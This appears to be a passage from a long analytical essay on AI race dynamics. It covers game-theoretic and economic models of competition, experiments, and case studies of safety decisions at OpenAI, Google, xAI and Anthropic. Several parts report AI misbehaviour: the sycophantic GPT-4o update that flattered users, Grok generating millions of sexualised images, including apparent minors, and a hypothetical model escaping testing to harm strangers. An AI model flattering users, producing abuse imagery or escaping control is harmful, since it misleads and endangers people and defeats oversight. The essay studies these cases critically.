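The teams in this model aren't motivated by money. Enmity, e, measures only how much worse a team thinks the world would be if the other side won, so two decent people can see each other this way without hatred. A founder who would give away every dollar can still have a high e if he thinks a rival would use AI to rule the world, as Musk feared Hassabis would.

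e covers only what a rival would do with an AI that works, but the fear that a rival is careless has much the same effect. A team that plans a safety level of 0.8 and believes its rival's is 0.3 expects to gain 0.5 by winning, even if e is zero. If both teams believe this about each other, both have a reason to hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

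The results change when teams learn how capable they are. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(ne − e + 1), capped at 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, so a larger lead allows more safety.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its safety below 0.2, and winning would then be worth less than 0.2 to that team. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the second team doesn't try to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.4, the second team would try.

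The formulas give these chances of disaster when m = 1:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |

Risk is lowest under ignorance in every row. Lower enmity also reduces risk much less when teams know only their own capability. With two teams, the risk stays above one in three however close enmity (e) gets to zero, because each team would still rather win than lose to a weaker team that has skipped more safety precautions.

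More information about rivals can sometimes make the race safer, though. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a paper from the research group GovAI, notes that a company that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk, while one that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability. The rumors about Anthropic's chatbot that reached Altman in 2022 were the kind of partial information that could lead a company to overinvest in this way.

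Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams, and concluded that "friendly teams make friendly AIs". Their advice depends on a very simple model that has a single winner, treats safety only as a delay, and leaves out customers, courts and agreements between the teams.

### If the winner doesn't take everything

AI companies have so far struggled to keep a large lead, as OpenAI's experience with its reasoning models shows. An article in Lawfare argues that an AI arms race has no finish line, and that the leader's progress often helps competitors catch up because knowledge leaks. If second place is worth nearly as much as first, a company has less reason to cut back on safety to win.

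But a race can be dangerous even if the loser stays in business. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modelled two firms that must decide whether to release an AI product now or test it first. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market, but not all of it. That advantage can lead both to release too early, even though they would earn more in total by waiting. In some cases, each would wait if it expected the other to, and they release early only because of what the economists call "fear of missing out".

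Adding competitors usually reduces safety in these models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI while spending billions of dollars to build it.

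Gan (2026) tried to quantify this effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three laboratories that divide their computing between customers, safety and research that makes AI more capable. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule made all three devote the same share of computing to capability research, set to maximize their joint payoff, it would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

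In Gan's model, laboratories race because they compete for a commercial prize and because each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates for all of them. When Gan removed the competition for the prize first, that step alone closed more than 90% of the gap in risk. The figure was 69% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed was set to 25% instead.

Gan assumed that companies are racing, so these numbers aren't evidence that they are. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would choose the speed assumed there. The comparison is more useful as an estimate of how much a common rule could achieve if the scenario were roughly right.

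Gan also found that the laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its discoveries immediately, since none could get ahead. This is consistent with the earlier result about information, because revealing a company's strength may frighten its rivals, while sharing its methods removes its lead. Real companies publish late and withhold a good deal, so they would get only part of the benefit.

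### When customers and courts reward care

In the original model, a company gives up one unit of speed for every unit of safety it adds. This is wrong for much ordinary safety work, because a chatbot that insults customers or invents legal advice is also a bad product.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) found a case in which competition raises spending on safety. Several firms, such as travel agencies, build chatbots on a model from one supplier. Accidents cost them money, so a firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take sales from the others. Competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. But the supplier may spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of a safer model. A frontier developer that sells access to its model is in the supplier's position. Tsoy's analysis also deliberately leaves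 out catastrophic risks.

Customers put much more pressure on companies to prevent harm to customers than to prevent harm to third parties. Trout (2025) draws this distinction in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which reviews the economics of accidents. Buyers who can judge a product's safety will pay more for a safer one, and firms with very similar products may even spend too much on safety to attract them. When buyers can't judge safety themselves, a firm's reputation can partly make up for this, but it works less well as competition increases. People who never bought the product can't apply this pressure. If a model escaped during testing and committed crimes against strangers, its developer's customers might notice nothing wrong with the service.

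Courts could fill this gap by making developers pay, but a firm can't pay more than it owns. For a company worth a trillion dollars, this limit matters only in a huge catastrophe, which is the case that worries people most. Trout thinks compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks could help, because a company would pay premiums based on the danger before anything went wrong. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so the proposal calls for some caution.

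The right amount of liability also isn't obvious. Choi and colleagues found that, in the simplest version of their model, a single firm's interests match society's when it bears the same share of the harm from an unsafe product as it keeps of the benefit from a safe one. If it pays for a quarter of the harm but keeps half the benefit, it will be too eager to release.

With two firms, competition can also cause too much delay. If pre-release tests aren't very informative, each firm may wait for the other to release the technology first and find out whether it is safe. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and stop the harm, which would not be true of an AI system that had escaped its developer's control.

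### Restraint without trust

Teams in the original model choose once, without seeing what the others do, whereas real companies can watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

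If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and even purely selfish firms keep to a safer pace without a government forcing them to. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

Secrecy makes it harder for companies to hold back, because a firm that can hide its progress for a few months can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favor openness about companies' internal capabilities, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that races were safest when teams didn't know one another's capabilities. The findings differ mostly because Armstrong and colleagues model a race with a single choice, in which a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting precautions. In a longer race, a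 team can also slow down when it sees its rival slow down. AI companies are closer to this longer race, so openness probably does more good than harm.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that each side may do better by pausing if the other also pauses. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose winning is worth W, a disaster means a loss of D, and the chance of disaster is p. A side that builds alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD, while each side gets zero if both pause. If the other side pauses, pausing is therefore better once p exceeds W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and Dario Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at least that high. Each side would still race if it expected the other to, so both need a way to check that the other has stopped. A reader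 of the essay added that leaders who expect powerful AI to save them from dying of old age may value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

Models differ on how much one careful company can do alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think that if a company could convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's calculations, competitors slow down only partly, so the industry gains much less safety than it would from a rule that binds everyone. In both cases, rivals have to believe the company's commitment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds only limited evidence that these work in the long term.

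### What experiments and other industries show

Direct tests of these theories are rare. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race game online in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The player who got furthest won a prize, but a winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

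The researchers found no difference in how careful players were when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, although they had predicted more care at the higher risk. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The rival's last move was a better predictor. When the two were level and a player had just chosen safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had just played unsafe. Players also seemed to take fewer risks when ahead, but that result was statistically fragile.

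This fits the idea that people cut corners because they see others do it. However, the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would act without one. Han's funding came from Aguirre's campaign group, the Future of Life Institute.

Better evidence comes from biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who compete to publish a protein's structure first. The scientists race mainly for credit, and a public database scores the quality of each structure objectively. They finished the most promising structures more than two months faster than the least promising ones, but those structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

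The link between a protein's promise and poor-quality work was weaker among government-funded groups that cared less about publishing first. This suggests that the cause was competition rather than promising proteins being harder to work on. In a survey experiment, researchers in several fields also worked faster and made fewer quality checks when they believed a project was very competitive. So people can do worse work in a race even when the prize is mostly recognition. Other scientists later repaired most of the damage by repeating the experiments, at a cost of billions of dollars, but nobody could repair an AI catastrophe that way.

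Airlines are the best-known case against the idea that rivalry reduces safety. After the United States freed them to compete on fares and routes in 1978, many people expected them to spend less on safety. The economist Nancy Rose found that accident rates up to 1986 were close to or slightly below their earlier trend, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors deregulation. Researchers writing in another Cato Institute article had expected more deaths but found no evidence of them.

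Airlines had strong reasons to stay safe, since a crash publicly kills their own customers and the government continued to regulate safety. Even so, Trout reviews studies which found that firms with low profit margins tend to have less safe products or more workplace injuries. This is a concern for AI companies that spend more than they earn, although some have plenty of cash.

The evidence on competition is mixed when the harm falls on outsiders, as with pollution. One study found that industries with fewer competitors invested more in controlling pollution, but later research contradicted it. The evidence on liability is clearer. Firms that couldn't have paid for the environmental damage they might cause took less care, and making them buy insurance could improve their record.

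## Have commercial pressures weakened safety decisions?

On 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could handle images and speech as well as text. Several OpenAI employees later told reporters that safety work had suffered under the deadline, as the race models predict.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test its models for serious dangers before release, partly with outside experts. That December it published its first safety framework, which graded each kind of danger as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if every grade was medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

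The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety team had about a week to test GPT-4o, and that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the paper. That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that staff had nine days and worked twenty hours a day, because executives wanted to draw attention away from Google. An analysis that staff finished after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for how persuasive a model could be.

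OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, but accepted that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week had been enough but wasn't the best way to work. The system card, published in August, rated persuasion as medium, so the framework would have allowed the release. In May, however, nobody had checked the results well enough to be sure of that. The claim about Google comes from unnamed sources, but the launch date supports it.

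Testing times seem to have shrunk further. OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4, and one tester told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper reported in April 2025 that testers now had days, and that some had less than a week for the reasoning model o3. Its sources blamed competition. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", and OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. METR, an outside tester, described its time with o3 as relatively short.

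The number of days spent on testing is a poor measure of care by itself. Automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took a team weeks, and testers already knew a lot about o3's predecessors. OpenAI has also widened its testing since then. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. But automated tests mostly check for dangers that someone has already thought of, and a person may need two months rather than a week to find an unexpected ability.

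OpenAI has described one case in which it gave too much weight to what users liked. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with almost anything they said. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but it went ahead because the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. It called this the wrong decision and said it would in future treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch. Even without greed, a company that measures success by how much people like its product will tend to overrule a tester who has only a bad feeling about it.

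### The promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years.

The pledge promised the team much less than a fifth of OpenAI's computers, though many people took it to mean a fifth. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, the team would get 20 units over four years, or about five a year. If the company was using 800 units a year by 2026, that would be less than 1% of its computing.

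Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got close to even the smaller amount, and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. Leike resigned that month, hours after Sutskever announced his departure. A few days later, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also accused OpenAI of letting safety "take a back seat to shiny products" (Nolan, 2025, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups.

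Leike was in a good position to know, and he blamed products. He was about to join Anthropic, a rival, but he probably didn't invent the complaint, since former colleagues could have contradicted it. Outsiders have no record of where the computing power went instead. OpenAI's leaders may have doubted that the research was worth the computing power. The team had also lost influence because Sutskever had voted to fire Altman six months earlier. There is therefore a stronger case that OpenAI broke its promise than that it did so for money.

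### Late system cards at Google and xAI

Google and OpenAI also promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish a safety report for each significant new public model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and soon offered it to all users of its free app, but it did not publish the first model card, its name for a system card, until about three weeks after the release.

Google said the release was experimental, it had already tested the model for safety, and a card would follow once the model was generally available. Its leaders were certainly thinking about competition. A month before the release, according to The New York Times, Sergey Brin told staff that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and urged them to work harder. But if Google had finished the tests, a few staff could have written up the results in a few days, and that work could hardly have affected the race.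 Google may have treated the card as a low priority, or it may not have wanted to tell competitors much. It published a card and a longer safety report when it launched Gemini 3 that November.

xAI was later still. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published the system card on 20 August, six weeks afterwards. It had also missed its own deadline in May for a final safety framework. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company in public, and both worked for competitors. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI, replied that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. xAI itself explained very little. It was a young company trying to catch up with larger ones, so competition is a plausible reason for the delay, and so is ordinary disorganisation. Grok 4.1 came with a card in November.

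### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the end of December 2025, users of Musk's social network X discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs if asked. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. xAI's own rules already banned sexualised images of children and pornographic images of real people.

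xAI had been selling permissiveness for some time. It had added a "spicy" setting to its image and video tool the previous August. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that the company had relaxed its controls on sexual material while Musk was pushing to make Grok more popular, and that he favored a measure of how many seconds people spent using it. If that is accurate, xAI loosened a safeguard to win users, which is about as direct as a commercial cause can be.

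Musk said in January that he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had made, and that the system refused illegal requests unless someone had found a way around its rules. X said it had no tolerance for such material. On 9 January it limited image-making on X to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but also meant charging for the feature. Within a week it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator had opened an investigation.

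Musk's opinions are the obvious alternative explanation. He had complained for years that other chatbots were censored, and he might have wanted a permissive Grok even if it lost him customers. His opinions and the commercial incentive both favored a permissive Grok, which probably made it harder for anyone inside the company to object.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

A frontier AI developer can also write into its safety framework that it may relax its requirements in response to competition. OpenAI did this in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

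Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that one company's safeguards are less valuable if others don't adopt them. Meta applied similar reasoning when it defined its highest risk level, which a model reaches only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A Meta model therefore doesn't reach that level if a competitor's model already offers an attacker the same help.

This reasoning works for some dangers. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from one unguarded chatbot, a second chatbot that gives the same instructions adds fairly little danger. The reasoning works badly for AI that might escape human control, because each new system brings its own chance of failure. If two unguarded systems each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, releasing the second would raise the total risk from 5% to nearly 10%.

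The clauses also worsen the race between AI companies. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the offending company slows this cycle but doesn't stop it, because everyone else still measures themselves against the least protective company.

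### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had gone further than its competitors in promising to pause AI development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the earliest of the companies' safety frameworks and set levels of capability and the safeguards each required. PC Gamer quoted the original wording, which obliged Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the promise also covered the release of models.

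People who describe Anthropic's old promise as unconditional overstate it a little, because it had exceptions from the beginning. The first version allowed the company to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly toward catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception in a footnote. The company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic said so publicly and pressed the American government to regulate.

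Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk low are among the recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic would still delay a model if it had a clear lead and strong evidence that nobody else would soon build a comparable one. It would also delay a model to match its competitors' level of care if every competitor with a comparable model could make a strong case that it had contained the risk. Both promises fit the race models, in which a leader can take more precautions when its lead is large. But neither promise would apply if a single careless competitor were close behind, which is when a pause would set Anthropic back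 most. Anthropic also decides for itself whether these conditions are met.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that it was high either. Second, governments had turned toward growth and competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to implement the safeguards for the most advanced models. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protecting a model from the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

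Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and weak regulation, according to Firstpost. One of its executives told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The new policy expands on this argument: a careful developer that pauses while careless ones continue lets them set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research.

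That argument may be correct, but it could also have been made in 2023, when Anthropic adopted the commitment even though OpenAI was ahead. Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. The company described this as being honest in good time. That description has some merit, since the alternative it considered was to define the next safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet. But a company that had never been willing to fall behind to keep its commitment would have done the same.

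It is harder to say whether money mattered separately from competition. Anthropic had announced a $30 billion investment twelve days earlier, and a promise to stop work is awkward for any company that has just taken that much money. But it was also refusing the Pentagon's terms the same week it changed the policy, so money was not its only consideration. Nobody has published evidence that an investor asked for the change.

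The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought this explanation left a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong", and reported that many close observers considered the commitment broken. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that Anthropic's policies had always focused more on distant catastrophes than on present harm, and that the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety". Her criticism is of what the policy covered, so it would apply equally to the old version.

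### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and sometimes asks outsiders to review it. These reports now partly replace the promise to pause, so their reliability matters.

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and counted one missing response as a no in its summary. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report.

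The next report, in August, covered a more consequential number: how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The February policy treats AI research as dangerously fast once a model can compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had revised the threshold by August but still measured its progress against a doubling. It told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. By METR's calculation, one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97.

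In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording was accurate as a best guess, but it left out how close the call was.

A commercial motive would not obviously lead Anthropic to play this down. The company was preparing to sell shares, and investors would probably have liked to hear that its research was accelerating. But regulators and worried employees would have liked it less, and crossing a threshold brings extra duties. A cautious scientist might also have chosen the same words because the measurement was so uncertain. METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October as between March 2024 and October 2025,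 but said that 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

The redactions are easier to connect to competition because Anthropic gave that as the reason. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Someone could sincerely want to keep such methods secret either from fear of an AI race or from a wish to win it.

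### Resignations and a public protest

Safety staff who resign in protest give up pay and often influence. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, left Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, had left that February and wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month over its advertisements, which she thought would give it strong incentives to override its own rules.

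Coxon's experience of two competing companies makes him harder to dismiss as a partisan of either. But he and Sharma described a general atmosphere, and in their public statements neither linked a specific weakened safeguard to a specific commercial reason. People who leave also tend to be the unhappiest, and those who think their employer balances safety and commercial pressure reasonably rarely publish letters saying so. Umoh adds in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the longer someone has worked on a technology they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell whether they are acting on principle or seeking absolution.

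Days after Coxon left, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies should slow the development of their most powerful models so that safety work could catch up. The limits he proposed depend on industry-wide agreement, as the scaling policy now does.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #86*).

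Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, sets out the center's charges that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The charge about the commitments is true. The signatories also wrote that Anthropic had "quietly" weakened its pledges. That isn't a fair description of the February change, because Anthropic published a long explanation the same day. It is a fairer description of the three further revisions Anthropic made by the end of May, which drew far less notice.

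A few of the people behind the statement had ties to Anthropic's competitors. Hendrycks, whose center organised it, became an adviser to xAI in 2023 for a token salary, and Igor Babuschkin, who signed it, was one of xAI's founders. Most of the others had no such connection, but they disagreed widely about what a safe company would do. Verdon, for example, could hardly agree on that with the campaigners for a pause who also signed.

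Amodei had answered many of the same charges in October, in a long reply to the safety advocate Nathan Calvin. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier, and that what it had done for safety at the expense of its business far outweighed the failings Calvin listed. He accepted that some of those failings were mistakes. According to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. But withdrawing almost any promise gives a company more flexibility, and this defense doesn't address the critics' main point, that the old policy was valuable because it was inflexible.

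### How outsiders rate the companies

The Future of Life Institute's index is the best-known attempt to compare the companies' safety practices. The institute gathers public evidence, sends each company a questionnaire and asks a panel of experts to grade the answers from A to F. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to 8 November that year, Anthropic came first with a C+. The institute added that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight.

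By July 2026 Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received failing grades. The Grok images appeared between the two editions and may have contributed to xAI's fall. Meta's rise suggests that founding ideals alone do not explain the rankings, because Meta made no founding promise about AI and still overtook xAI, which Musk presented as a safer alternative.

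The reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models at some point, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Defense contracts are lucrative, so money may have influenced the reversals, but so may a changed view of what democracies need from AI companies.

These grades measure what companies disclose as well as what they do, so a company with careful private practices but poor paperwork will score badly, and one with a good policy department will score well. Mistral complained that the method penalises models with published weights, whose users can add their own safeguards, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company's rank can also fall because a competitor improved. The institute's president, Aguirre, and its chair, Tegmark, signed the statement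 against Anthropic, but the institute ranked Anthropic first in 2025. Its politics therefore don't seem to decide the grades.

The companies' grades have moved in different directions under the same competitive pressure, which suggests that their leaders still have some choice. If competition were weakening safety equally at every company, their grades should all be falling. The grades can't show why a company behaved as it did.

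### Sorting the cases

The evidence that commercial or competitive pressure caused a decision is direct when people involved in the decision say so. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is the clearest case, because the company itself cited competition as a reason, although it didn't mention profit. OpenAI's flattering update comes next, since the company admitted that it had given users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts. For GPT-4o, the shorter tests of 2025, and the images made with Grok, the evidence comes from unnamed insiders who spoke to reporters. It is good but weaker, and the companies dispute some of it. Leike's account of the Superalignment team also belongs in this group, though the cause is less certain.

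The only evidence that commercial pressure delayed Google's model card and xAI's system card is suggestive timing. The same is true of its influence on Anthropic's decision on 14 May 2025 that its stricter security standard no longer had to protect models from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. The company said that the relevant dangers came mainly from many users misusing a model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little risk. This explanation is reasonable, but a company that couldn't meet its own standard in time might have given the same one.

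Changes in technical judgement better explain other revisions. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequency ahead of quality. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, which could miss new dangers. The ambiguous biology results are a similar reason to distrust sharp thresholds. But they don't explain why Anthropic gave up its duty to stop, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could pause until it knows. Anthropic cited its competitors as the reason for that part of the decision.

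## When have AI companies given up money or advantage for safety?

Two days after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, although the government had threatened to ban its products. In quieter decisions, AI companies have held back a few models over safety concerns or released them to selected customers first. These cases are the best evidence that the companies care about something besides money, but critics respond to all of them by saying that caution is good advertising.

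### Is caution just advertising?

A reputation for safety can attract customers and researchers. It can also help a developer when governments are deciding how strictly to regulate AI.

The companies' defenders reply that a reputation for caution is profitable only if a company keeps its promises when they are costly, because customers give no credit for a promise they expect it to break as soon as money is at stake. That is true, but a company could keep a costly promise for purely commercial reasons. Suppose the reputation is worth $1 billion in future profit, and breaking a promise would destroy it. A company that cared only about money would accept a $200 million loss to keep its word, and so would a sincere one. Only the sincere company would accept a $5 billion loss.

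A sacrifice is therefore evidence against the advertising theory if the company gave up more than it could plausibly gain from a good reputation, or if it had no reason to think anyone would hear about the sacrifice. When the sacrifice is small, the public may not need to care about the motive, because the company behaves carefully either way. The motive would matter a great deal near the end of a race to AGI, when a company might lose a lot by waiting and, if it expected to win, might no longer care what its customers thought.

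### The first Claude

Anthropic had trained its first Claude model by the summer of 2022 but held it back for at least six months. It released the chatbot on 14 March 2023, according to Willison's *Introducing Claude* (2026). Amodei said the company had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

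It is hard to estimate how much Anthropic lost by waiting to release Claude. ChatGPT came out three and a half months earlier and attracted hundreds of millions of users, some of whom Anthropic might have won by going first. But in 2022 Anthropic was a small company and nobody knew how many people wanted a chatbot, so the loss probably looked much smaller then than it does now. Losing the lead didn't ruin the business, since by November 2026 investors valued Anthropic more highly than OpenAI.

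The delay also failed to prevent a race, since mere rumors of Anthropic's chatbot were enough to make Altman hurry.

Publicity is a poor explanation for this decision, because hardly anyone outside the industry knew at the time that Claude existed. Amodei has since got some good publicity from the story, which Tech Newsday reported the day after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But a company seeking publicity would not normally wait years for it.

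Fear of starting a race can explain only part of the delay, because Anthropic waited another three and a half months after ChatGPT's release had started one. It may have wanted more time for safety research, or the product may not have been ready. If the product wasn't ready, Anthropic gave up less than Amodei suggests.

### The terms Anthropic refused

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history of the military dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass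 surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

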